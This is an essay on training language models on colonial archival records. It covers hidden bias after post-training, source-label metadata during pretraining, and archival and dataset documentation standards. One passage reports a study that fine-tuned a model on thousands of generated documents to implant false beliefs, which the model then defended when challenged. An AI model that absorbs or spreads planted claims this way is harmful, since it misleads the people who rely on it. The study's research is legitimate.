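Chatbots rarely call anyone a savage, partly because developers train them not to. Several studies suggest this training removes open prejudice better than indirect prejudice. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The finished models could seem unbiased when asked about race directly, but indirect tests still found stereotypes. One reason seems to be that post-training made the models 52.2% less likely to take "black" and "white" as referring to race in ambiguous contexts. They may therefore have failed to recognise some situations in which they should have avoided a stereotype.

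In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train Llama 3 8B on people's preferences. They tested it for open prejudice against African Americans, and for covert prejudice with matched guises, in which a model judges the writers of similar statements in African American English and standard English. They concluded that current methods are inadequate for reducing covert bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research finding that explicit bias falls as models get larger while implicit bias rises.

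Colonial attitudes could persist in a similar way. A chatbot might reject the claim that Africans cannot govern themselves but still recommend a foreign administrator more often when a story is set in Africa. These studies start with finished pretraining corpora, so they cannot trace a remaining prejudice to any particular text. To do that, researchers have to vary the pretraining text and then give every model the same post-training.

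Tice and colleagues post-trained their four models, which reduced the effect of the added text about AI but did not eliminate it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although it had started out worse. So a bad influence in pretraining does not always leave a worse model after post-training.

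Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Adding more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. This made the toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. After this adjustment, models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic than the others, up to a point.

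This is an argument for keeping offensive archival text, but it depends on developers being able to recognise that text as offensive. Abuse on 4chan is easier to identify than a calm report that recommends "firm measures" against a village, and toxicity filters already tend to miss such language. Developers may have more trouble suppressing an attitude if they can't find examples of it.

A difference between models can also stay hidden until later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a small model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version finished on ordinary web text and another on text about harmful requests and how to handle them. After fine-tuning on example conversations, all six scored within about one percentage point of each other on tests of ability and of refusing harmful requests.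 The researchers then trained them on pairs of answers to favour the higher-rated one. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text version and by 24.0 points in the safety-text version.

The effect depended on the safety text coming last, and it nearly disappeared when that text was only a few hundredths of a percent as large as everything before it. The billion or so tokens of transcribed Dutch colonial papers would be an even smaller share, 0.003–0.007% of the 14 to 36 trillion tokens used for large models in 2025. This suggests one archive would have little hidden effect of this kind on a large model, although Lu and colleagues measured refusals rather than attitudes.

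Factual traces seem to last longer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one of which had trained on extra documents. After both went through identical post-training, nine tenths of the raw difference that revealed this exposure remained. This result is about how models retain documents, and a model can retain a racist report without presenting its views as correct. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), two 2025 studies found that behaviours learned in pretraining are particularly hard to remove later.

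Whether post-training appears to remove an attitude or only hide it depends on the attitude, whether the post-training addresses it, and how researchers test for it, so these findings don't support a general rule.

### An experiment on archival text

To isolate the influence of archives, developers could train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without its archival records, give both the same post-training, and ask both the same questions. They would have to replace the missing records with other text so that both models trained on the same amount. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a corpus, they replaced it by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus.

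The result would be more informative with a third model, trained on novels, travel books and newspapers from the same period and about the same colonies instead of on the archive. If its answers were as demeaning as the archive model's, the cause would be old text in general rather than official records. This test resembles the comparison between scripted and unscripted Chinese news.

The Dutch East India Company papers and related records would be a practical choice because they are already transcribed. At about a billion tokens, they would make up roughly 0.2% of a corpus the size of the one in the AI experiment. Repeating them five or six times would raise that to about 1%. Testing both amounts would show whether the effect grows with the archive's share.

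The questions should come in several kinds:

- direct questions about the colonies in the records
- the same questions in officials' wording
- indirect tests, such as choosing a leader for a fictional village
- questions on unrelated subjects, to see whether an old voice spreads

The researchers would ask the models the direct and indirect questions in Dutch and English, before and after post-training. If a difference between the models disappeared in answers to the direct questions but not the indirect ones, post-training would have hidden the attitude without removing it. Judges should not know which model wrote each answer.

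Researchers would need about 5,400 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 17.9% in the invented example. They would need about 200 from each to have the same chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 10%. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, so a real test would need many different questions.

Each training run in the AI experiment took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Three models, each trained twice to allow for chance differences between runs, would take about 120,000 hours. Adding the archive only at the end of pretraining would take much less computing time, but this could exaggerate the archive's influence. In the AI experiment, text that came late had a larger effect on the models before post-training.

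Even with an archive removed, both models would be trained on some of the officials' phrases, because historians quote officials' reports and newspapers of the time reprinted them. The experiment would therefore measure what the archival files add to a corpus that already contains those quotations and reprints. Developers face the same choice between corpora when deciding whether to include the files.

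## Source labels during training

A developer who includes colonial files in a corpus could also tell the model where each file came from. Archivists have often recorded this already, but in most corpora the information never reaches the model.

### Metadata beside the text and labels inside it

Common Corpus lists each document's date, title and licence in fields next to the text. Developers can use such fields to select documents, but ordinary pretraining uses only the text. The model can therefore distinguish a 1910 police report from a historian's criticism of it only by their wording. A source label adds some of this information to the training text, usually in a line before the document.

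The training procedure hardly changes. With a label c, the usual penalty for each token, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), becomes

−log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model can use the source label in every prediction. Developers usually exclude the label's tokens from the training loss, so the model learns to use labels but not to generate them.

In a small experiment, Beelen and van Strien (2022, *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*) further trained a model that predicts hidden words on nineteenth-century British newspapers, putting the year of publication before each passage. They then gave it a sentence about the monarch with the word before "Majesty" hidden. The model filled in "her" when the label was 1860 and "his" when it was 1810. The rest of the sentence was the same, so the model must have used the year to tell Victoria from George III.

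Researchers have also tried labels for a newspaper's politics. In the collection they used, about 83% of the text from liberal papers came from a single London title, *The Sun*, so the label "liberal" may have taught the model that paper's habits more than liberal opinion. A label such as "colonial police" would have the same weakness if most of the surviving reports came from one district.

### Metadata conditioning

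AI developers became interested in labels mainly because they can make training cheaper. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the one label that almost every web document has, its web address. Their method has three steps:

1. For the first 90% of training, put the name of the source website before each document.
2. Calculate the penalty only on the document, not on the label.
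3. For the last 10%, train on documents without labels, so that the model also works without them.

Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens using source labels. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of unlabelled text. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Labels also helped at the three other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training run, although the researchers argue that chance differences between runs are small.

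The final phase without labels was essential. When every training document had a label, the average score on unlabelled test questions fell to 50.3%, well below the ordinary model's.

The labels reduced the amount of training data needed even when they were meaningless, since the model did just as well when the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string. They conclude that labels help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. This is encouraging for archives, because a fonds also groups documents by origin, and its reference code could serve as a label even though it means nothing to an outsider.

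The meaning of a label does matter when someone uses the finished model. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% when the name of a trivia site came before the questions, 53.6% with the name of the forum 4chan, and 54.7% with no name. Invented website names also helped when they suited the test. When the model wrote freely after the name of Wikipedia's English site, it was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model with no label.

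This ability to choose makes labels attractive for colonial records. In principle, a user could ask one model for the police account of an event and then for a historian's. But the websites in the experiment differed in quality and tone, and nobody has shown that labels can separate two well-written accounts of the same event.

### Weaker results

Other researchers have found smaller benefits, or none. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Adding web addresses again reduced the amount of training data needed, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, the labelled model averaged 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. When the researchers copied the method of training with labels and finishing without them, they found no gain. They suggest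 that different data, models and testing software could explain this.

Labels can also interfere with each other. Adding a quality score to the web address lowered the average score from 47.8% to 46.1%, below that of the ordinary model. Giving a model everything an archivist knows about a record may therefore make it perform worse.

In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label on the same nine tests.

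| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Website name only | 47.2% |
| Quality score, detailed scale | 47.3% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% |

Detailed labels helped a little, but broad ones did not. Naming the office that wrote a document might therefore improve a model's general ability, while a broad label such as "government document" might not. However, all the differences are about one percentage point or less, and none of the tests measures whose account a model gives.

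*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studies a plausible explanation for the need for worked examples, using artificial languages that the researchers could fully control. They built 32 grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, and generated sentences from every grammar. Some models saw labels for three or all five of the choices before half of their training sentences. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

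| Labels in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| Three of five | 7.2% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 83.0% |

The models trained with labels were worse at recognising a grammar from a few symbols, probably because the label had so often identified it during training. With a longer opening, they did as well as the models trained without labels, or slightly better. Higuchi and colleagues also found that labels helped models predict the next symbol only if the label was present when the model was used.

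Natural language is far less strict than these grammars, so the losses would probably be much smaller in a real model. Still, the labelled models did worst on short questions with no label, which are what most people ask a chatbot.

### Labels and conflicting answers

The experiment most relevant to archives used questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked the models 1,700 such questions about 17 countries. They asked each question twice, labelled with a different country each time, and counted how often the model's preference switched to the right answer for each country.

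| Model size | Labels only with the question | Labels in training and with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with labels helped, but by less than three percentage points. Using a larger model helped far more, though even that model failed on about three quarters of the pairs. Without a label on the question, the model had no way to tell the two versions apart, so it could not switch at all.

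Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent at a time out of the training text. The models then predicted news from that continent less well, with or without labels. Labels can't make up for accounts missing from the corpus, though they can help a model sort the ones it has. The researchers still advise developers to keep information about origin, since doing so adds little overhead and the benefit was consistent.

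### Labels of reliability

A label could also indicate how far to trust a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn this without being told. They replaced the names of famous people with random codes, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about each person and on separate statements that claimed to identify the person behind each code. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only when the statement agreed with the answers and the other only when it did not.

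The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, with the same tags but no questions. The model later answered questions about these people better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag, although no one had told it which tag was reliable. The effect was small and grew with the size of the model. Oddly, in a more direct test, the model absorbed statements with a tag it had never seen even better than those with the reliable tag.

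"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. That could work against colonial subjects. If newspapers and textbooks repeat what officials reported, statements labelled "official" will agree with much of the corpus, and a model might learn to absorb statements with that label more readily. A petition that contradicts them would look unreliable because no other text repeated it.

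Developers could instead write the warnings, but a warning that comes after training seems to have limited effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each of several false claims, mixed with ordinary web pages. The model usually came to treat a claim as true, and often defended it when challenged. When a prompt told the finished model that it had been trained on something false, its belief weakened only slightly. Beliefs in egregious claims, such as a new law of gravity, were less robust. Most errors in colonial reports are more plausible, such as a false claim that outside agitators persuaded a village not to pay its tax, so a warning might have less effect on the errors readers most need to be warned about. A warning beside each document during training could work differently, because the model would learn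 from the warning and the claim together.

The same researchers put a neutral marker before each generated document and used it, together with the web pages, to keep the model from bringing up the false claim in unrelated conversations. This worked, so a label may limit when a model mentions a claim without changing whether it treats the claim as true.

Other tests put the label in the user's prompt, which shows how trained models react to named sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a government source to a newspaper, and both to an individual or a social media account. Repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse the preference. It is sensible to trust a civil registry for many of these facts, such as a date of birth, but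 less sensible to trust the police about their own use of force. A developer who labels a report "police" as a caution might lead the model to trust it more.

Telling a model that a source is unreliable doesn't solve this. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time, which should count as evidence against the answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt called its source 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when the prompt called it 90% reliable, but Qwen3-32B followed sources described as poor and good at similar rates. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced 43.1% of the summaries in one set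 by Llama 3.3 70B.

### Labels after the text

If the label follows the document and counts towards the penalty, the model has to predict the source from the text. The newspaper model could infer dates in a similar way. When Beelen and van Strien hid the year before a passage about the Crimean War, its best guesses were 1854, 1855 and 1856. A model with this skill might recognise an unsigned page as a police report. Training a model to predict labels also seems to help its general ability a little. In Fan and Hashemi's comparison, training with detailed topic labels after the text matched ordinary training while using 20% less data.

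Source-aware training teaches a model to cite its training documents by identifier. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every pretraining document a unique identifier, then uses some of the documents to train the model to answer questions and name the document behind each answer. It then tests whether the model can also cite documents that appeared only in pretraining. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses titles as identifiers, changing duplicate titles and merging nearly identical documents.

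Archives would suit this approach in one respect, because their reference codes are already unique and stable. But merging similar documents would have the same drawback for archives as deduplication. A citation also identifies only a claim's source, so a reader who followed one to a police report would still need to know why the police wrote it.

### Provenance marks as contamination

The TypewriterLM team, whose model is trained on text up to 1913, took the opposite approach and removed marks of origin. The scanned books contain ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", library mottoes, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors. Modern libraries added many of these marks long after the books were published, so the additions can introduce later language and dates into a model that should know nothing after 1913. Luo and colleagues note that TimeCapsule, a model trained on text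 from 1800 to 1875, still sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

Archivists use stamps and donors' notes as evidence of how a book passed from one owner to another, but these marks contaminate the training data of a historical language model, so removing them is reasonable. However, the clean-up removed more than later additions. It also removed title-page lines giving a book's price or its publisher's address, and credits for editors and shorthand writers in the Old Bailey trial reports. The shorthand writers helped to make those records, and their credits may be as old as the trials.

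The two practices are compatible if builders separate the creation of a document from its later custody. They could strip the stamps from the page and add a label that gives only the author and the year, both known at the time. The label would have to omit the file's later history, since a model of 1913 should not learn, for example, that officials shipped a Kenyan file to Britain half a century later. A general-purpose model has no such limit, and for its users that transfer may be one of the most important facts about the file.

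Accurate labels would also need better catalogues. The leaks that Luo and colleagues traced came from long official series that the catalogue dated by their first year. Labels based on those dates would have marked a text from 1918 as written in 1882.

### One police report with three labels

Suppose the following report survives from the East African village that refused to pay its hut tax in 1910. (The report and its labels are invented.)

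> Party proceeded to the village on the 14th instant. Eleven huts were burned and order was restored. The natives have since paid.

A developer could put it into a corpus in three ways.

| Version | Text before the report |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| Web address | The address of the report's page on a national archive's website |
| Archival label | Creator: Assistant Superintendent of Police. Date: 16 March 1910. Purpose: to account to the Provincial Commissioner for the use of force. Series: Provincial correspondence on taxation. |

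Without a source label, the model can learn the facts and the phrasing, including the placement of "order was restored" straight after the burning of homes. It may also infer from words like "natives" and "instant" that the text is old and official, but the text doesn't show that the writer commanded the men who burned the huts.

The web address groups the report with everything else on the archive's site, which could help the model tell archival records from blogs or novels. But the address names the institution that holds the report, not the office that wrote it, so the villagers' petition on the same site would get nearly the same label. If a historian also posted the report online, that copy's address would group it with the historian's own writing.

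A model could learn much more from the archival label. The creator's title connects the report with other police reports, so the model could learn how police wrote about their own violence. The date distinguishes a report written in 1910 from one written in the 1950s. The series connects the report with the villagers' complaint and the commissioner's reply, which restores a little of the context that a fonds preserves. The model could also learn from the stated purpose that the writer had something to justify.

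This is speculation, because no one has trained a model on labels of this kind. Four fields might interfere with one another, as the web address and quality score did. Purposes written in free prose might vary too much to be useful for grouping documents. The model could also learn to treat statements as more trustworthy when they have a police label.

The wording of the label matters too. Archivists often keep the title that an office gave its own files, so a label taken from a series called "Native unrest" would put the officials' judgement before every document in it, even a petition that never used the phrase. An archivist would have to decide whether to keep the old title, and someone would have to describe the purpose of thousands of series.

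A useful test would be to train the same model separately on each of the three versions of a large set of records. Researchers could then ask each trained model about events for which both police and villagers left accounts, and check whether it can give either account on request and attribute it correctly. They should include questions with no label, since labels might improve answers to one kind of question and worsen answers to the other.

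### Questions without labels

Even if the archival label worked perfectly, a user who asks why the huts were burned would not include it in the question. The model could give the officials' explanation or the historians' on request, but its answer to an unlabelled question would still combine the two, much like a weighted average of the sources. If the question used the officials' wording, the answer would still lean towards their explanation.

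Developers could add a hidden label to every question. This is straightforward for questions about census agencies, because a chatbot can often detect its user's country, but no fact about the user determines whose account of 1910 to give. If the developer always chose the label of a recent academic history, most users would probably get a better answer than the police report offers, but the developer would have chosen the source for them.

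A better answer might say that the police reported burning eleven huts to restore order, and that the villagers described the same events differently. Post-training could reward answers like this, and a model trained with source labels might learn more easily to attribute each claim to its source. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with post-training, so this too is untested.

Labels also make it easier for a model to fabricate a source. The invented website names in Gao and colleagues' experiment improved the model's scores even though no documents came from those sites. Similarly, if a user asked for a "petition from the villagers, 1910" and no such petition survived, the model would probably write a convincing one.

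## What dataset documentation can carry

If a chatbot invents a petition from villagers in 1910, a historian can check the archive's catalogue and find no such document. Like archive catalogues, dataset documentation is written for people to read. It is usually in a file beside the training text, and dataset builders could use it to pass on much of what archivists know about colonial records.

### Archival description

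Many archives describe their holdings using ISAD(G), a standard that the International Council on Archives published in 1994 and revised in 1999. It has 26 elements, of which six are essential: reference code, title, creator, date, extent and level of description. Others cover the records' past owners, what archivists or officials destroyed, how the records are arranged and who may see them.

The archivist describes the whole fonds first, then each series, each file and sometimes each item. To avoid repetition, the archivist gives a fact only once, at the highest level to which it applies. The history of the provincial administration would therefore appear in the description of the fonds, and the entry for the 1910 tax file might have only a title, a date and a number. A developer who copied only that entry would lose most of the context.

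Some records also fit badly into a single hierarchy. A police report on the village belongs to the history of both the police who wrote it and the commissioner who received it. Records in Contexts, the council's newer standard, describes records, people, organisations and activities separately and then links them. An archivist could link the report to the superintendent as its author, the commissioner as its recipient and the villagers as its subject. The first full version came out in 2023, so most existing catalogues follow the older model.

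### Formats for datasets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset have a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The builder answers set questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what others should use it for. ISAD(G) has no equivalent for some of these questions, such as whether the people in the data knew about the collection and agreed to it.

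A dataset card is usually shorter. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, it has a few machine-readable fields, such as licence and language, and as much free text as the builder chooses to write.

Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is written mainly for software to read. It lists a dataset's files and the type of data in each column, so that a program can load them automatically. It also has fields for the dataset's name, description, licence and creator. An optional extension adds fields for details such as known biases and sensitive information.

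The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they took the most content from, and describe other sources more generally. A company that trained on Common Corpus might have to name it but would not have to list the collections inside it, so a reader of the summary could not tell whether the model had trained on a colonial archive.

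### Appraisal records and review

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) argue that dataset builders should borrow archivists' procedures as well as their forms. A datasheet mostly describes the finished dataset. Archivists also keep records of how they chose the material, because they expect later generations to use those records along with the collection.

Their main example is the Hoover archives at Stanford, which collect material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions. Based on an interview with the archivists, they describe four levels of decision:

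1. A committee writes a mission statement that sets out which subjects to collect.
2. A committee turns this into a policy on what to look for and where.
3. Curators judge whether a particular group of papers fits the policy, considering its rarity, authenticity and future value.
4. Staff index the folders or documents and may discard some as irrelevant or too private.

Jo and Gebru call this amount of review and record-keeping "unheard of" in machine learning, and accept that it would add cost and delay. It could be worth the expense for colonial records. If a corpus lacked a series of police reports, a later developer could learn from the documentation whether the builders had never obtained them, had lost them to a quality filter or had rejected them as too offensive.

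The Dutch GPT-NL project comes fairly close to archival appraisal, since its team examined each collection and could reject it after a risk analysis. But van Oort and colleagues do not name any collection that the team rejected at that stage, as an appraisal record would. Their corpus has 21 Dutch collections, few enough for several people to review each one. With millions of web pages, reviewers could only agree on the rules and check samples.

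Review by several people does not make a selection fair. Traditional archives had professional staff and procedures but, as Jo and Gebru point out, concentrated on governments and social elites until the rise of social history in the 1960s. A written record of selection decisions does make them easier for outsiders to challenge.

### Datasheets for heritage collections

In *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets*, Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues (2023) adapted the datasheet for libraries, archives and museums. They compare a digitised collection to a ziggurat, a stepped tower, because each stage of selection leaves less material than the one before. Their datasheet therefore covers the selection criteria and digitisation process as well as the dataset itself. It also records the version, because digitised collections keep growing and two developers who use the same newspaper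 collection a year apart may have different texts.

They also explain that heritage staff who are used to writing careful descriptions might find a standard form too restrictive. The group therefore lets institutions choose which questions to answer. This makes the form easier to adopt, but it also allows an institution to skip an awkward question, such as what its predecessors destroyed.

Alkemade and colleagues report that historians and heritage staff generally consider it wrong to alter a historical dataset to make it more balanced. They would leave the records as they are and explain the imbalance in the datasheet. They also recommend a warning that historical data is mostly unsuitable for modern applications, which a developer training a general chatbot on it would be ignoring. Common Corpus, by contrast, used a language model to rewrite toxic passages.

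*Template* (Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues, 2023) is a first version of a template for documenting datasets. Its opening section covers why the dataset was created and who had a financial interest in it.

There is some evidence that datasheets are being adopted. Alkemade and colleagues list datasheets for the annotated VOC wills, a British Library collection of nineteenth-century books and a Dutch press photography archive, among others. Giovanni Colavizza worked on the wills and also co-wrote the template, so the early examples come partly from people connected with it. Transkribus' *Curating Datasets for Handwritten Sources* advertises a workshop that teaches archivists and researchers to write datasheets for handwritten material. A reading list from the KNAW Humanities Cluster, a group of Dutch research institutes, includes a toolkit for web archives from 2024 and guidelines on ethical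 and legal issues from 2025. Luthra and Eskevich, in *Data-Envelopes for Cultural Heritage*, propose another format, adapted from existing ones. This suggests growing interest but no settled standard, and nobody seems to have counted how many collections have a datasheet.

### Two meanings of provenance

AI researchers usually use "provenance" to mean where a single item or dataset came from, whether anyone has altered it and what its licence allows. A prominent example is the Data Provenance Initiative, in which Longpre and colleagues trace the sources and licences of AI datasets. In this work, a "creator" is mainly someone with rights over a text, who may want payment, control or credit. Developers need provenance information to avoid lawsuits and tampered data.

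Archivists use "provenance" to mean the relations within a whole body of records, and many now include the society that produced it. The Canadian archivist Tom Nesmith illustrated this in 2006 with a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. An AI developer might record Steinbruck's name, the date and that the copyright has expired. For Nesmith, the journal's provenance also includes the Indigenous practice of writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Indigenous woman and the wider relations between Europeans and Indigenous peoples. It also includes the family who kept the journal and the editors and translators who helped turn it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

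Using the narrower meaning, a developer could trace the text of Thiberius Domingo's will from the page in The Hague through the scan and the transcription to a dataset, and confirm that anyone may use it. That history would be complete and correct without mentioning Poedak, the enslaved woman the will freed. An archivist using the broader meaning would also describe the system of slavery that let Domingo decide her future, and the nineteenth-century index that left her out.

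Provenance in this sense is an interpretation, so archivists have to revise it. Jeurgens and Kappelhof (2012), in *Colonial Archives*, note that much previously unknown material on the Netherlands and the Indonesian archipelago has come to light in recent decades. A datasheet that a developer never updates would miss such discoveries. Some archival scholars therefore want AI projects to employ "data archivists" to research and maintain these descriptions.

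A practical drawback of the broader meaning is that it has no obvious limit. The society that produced a web crawl, for example, is most of the world. A developer could reasonably apply the broader meaning to a few dozen collections, but would have to record only the source and licence of the rest.

### Caswell's objection

The archival scholar Michelle Caswell doubts that archives should become data at all. In the position paper *Against Archival Collections as Data* (2023), she argues that archives can lose their context and meaning in the process. If she is right, a better datasheet would describe that loss but not reverse it.

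Caswell and Marika Cifor had earlier argued that archivists have responsibilities to the people described in records, many of whom never knew about the records or never wanted them. Someone whose ancestor appears in a colonial police file may gain little from an honest datasheet if the file still circulates as training text.

People who publish collections as data reply that others already use the material this way, so institutions should supply the context. Alkemade and colleagues welcome technology companies' interest in heritage data but warn that collections without context are prone to misuse. In KB Lab's *Contextualising Collections with ‘Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets’*, Steven Claeyssens of the Dutch national library, who co-wrote the template, argues that libraries have always influenced how people see history by what they keep, and now also do so by what they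 make searchable for people and machines.

This reply works well for researchers who read the documentation. It is less convincing for model training, because a developer can download the text and ignore the datasheet. The argument that companies will use the material anyway is weaker for handwritten files than for printed books, because the archive or a partner project often transcribes the files. Archives therefore still have a choice about many colonial records, and can consult the communities concerned first.

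### One series of company papers

GLOBALISE transcribed the Dutch East India Company's series of "letters and papers received" from Asia. According to Pennings's *Origin and Administration of the VOC Archives*, the governor-general and council in Batavia and the company's other settlements sent letters, diaries and minutes home on the return ships each year. The directors wanted six copies of everything important, one for each of the company's regional chambers. The clerks in Batavia could not keep up, so only the Amsterdam and Zeeland chambers received copies regularly. The company kept its papers strictly secret from outsiders.

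In the winter of 1821–22 the Dutch government sold between 9,500 and 10,000 volumes from the company's pay office, mostly from the seventeenth century. A royal decree of 1832 ordered the sale of another 5,136 volumes and 1,851 files of letters, mainly pay and financial records. The directors' secret archives were disposed of in the same clearance. Readers therefore cannot compare the surviving letters with many of the company's accounts and secret papers.

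Other parts of the description come from the archive's finding aid, the *Inventaris van het archief van de Verenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie (VOC), 1602-1795 (1811)* of the Nationaal Archief (Dutch National Archives).

| Field | Entry for the letters and papers received |
|---|---|
| Creator | The governor-general and council in Batavia, and other company settlements |
| Purpose | To inform the directors in the Dutch Republic |
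| Known destruction | The sales of 1821–22 and 1832 removed related pay, financial and secret records |
| People described but not consulted | Asian rulers, traders and workers, and enslaved people |
| Offensive terms | Officials' terms for colonised and enslaved people; the online finding aid has a notice about language |
| Access limits | Fully open, with no copyright restrictions; some originals are too fragile to consult freely |

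The next table compares where a builder could put each entry. "Own field" means the format has a specific element or question for the entry.

| Field | ISAD(G) | Datasheet | Croissant | A single page after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Own field | Free text | Free text | Lost unless the page names its writer |
| Purpose | Free text | Free text | Free text | Usually lost |
| Known destruction | Own field | Free text | Free text | Lost |
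| People not consulted | Free text | Own field | Free text | Names may remain, but not the lack of consent |
| Offensive terms | Free text | Own field | Free text | The terms remain without the warning |
| Access limits | Own field | Own field | Licence only | Lost |

Datasheets and Croissant both have a place to name the dataset's creator, so a builder could enter "GLOBALISE" and never mention Batavia. ISAD(G) is better for documenting the records' creators and any destruction of records, while datasheets are better for documenting consent and offensive content, so a builder would do well to combine them. The EU summary has no field for any of the six entries.

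### Shuffled documents

Developers normally mix documents in random order before training, so that the model does not train on thousands of similar ones in a row. A page from 1772 in Open Archieven's *Browse transcripts* could easily lose its meaning this way. It is part of a numbered list of copied letters, including a secret one to Semarang in Java. Below the transcription, the site gives the archive, the series and the volume number, 3312. A reader can use those details to look for the letters themselves, while a model would have only the list.

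The GLOBALISE transcriptions cover about 6,900 inventory numbers and 4.8 million scans, or roughly 700 scans per volume. If a developer added them as single-page documents to Common Corpus, which has roughly 517 million documents, each page would have about a one in 750,000 chance of being followed by another from the same volume. The developer could limit this loss of context by using Smit's dataset of document boundaries to keep the pages of each letter together.

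After the company's papers moved to the State Archives in 1856, the archivist J.K.J. de Jonge did something similar by hand. He took apart the earliest volumes of this series and sorted the documents by trading post to make them easier to consult. Pennings explains that this obscured where the documents had come from and how they were connected. Two later archivists corrected the arrangement around 1900. A developer who keeps the volume and page numbers can also restore a dataset's order, but a model trained on the shuffled pages would have to be retrained.

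### GPT-NL's documentation

GPT-NL publishes more documentation than most model projects. The team gathered what it could about each collection from existing descriptions and, in some cases, from the people who had made or collected it. Van Oort and colleagues release the resulting metadata with the corpus, including each collection's risk level. In a sample of 100 documents, they found no personal information that the software had missed, but they warn that some may remain elsewhere. A clean sample of that size is compatible with missed information in as many as 3% of documents.

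The metadata has fields for a collection's origin, licence, quality and period, and for notes on personal information and offensive language. GPT-NL's example entry describes six combined corpora from the Dutch Language Institute. One is a set of thirteenth-century texts, including official documents, that the linguist Maurits Gysseling published between 1977 and 1987. But the "collector" field names "Middle Dutch authors". The form has no field for authors, so whoever completed it probably put them in the closest one. A colonial governor could likewise be listed as the "collector" of his own reports.

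Several answers in the entry, including some about harmful language, are just "unclear". That is more helpful than a blank, because a later user knows that someone considered the question and could not answer it.

The project also uses Croissant to describe its data during processing. In the version that de Oliveira Filho and colleagues documented in November 2025, each text has an identifier, the name and web address of its source, and the time of extraction. The quality filters add 18 fields, such as average word length and the proportion of lines with ellipses. No field records the office that wrote a document, its series or its past owners. Some of the schema was unfinished, with a placeholder for the licence and a note to fix one description later, so the final release may be more complete.

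Software can easily calculate the average word length of every document, but a person has to find out who wrote a letter and why. Archivists have already done much of that research for the company papers. One extra field with the archive and inventory numbers, such as 1.04.02 and 3312, would let users of the dataset find that research.

### Indigenous labels and consent

A licence field does not record a community's wishes. A builder using Croissant could correctly list a colonial official's description of a ceremony as public domain even if the community considers the ceremony private.

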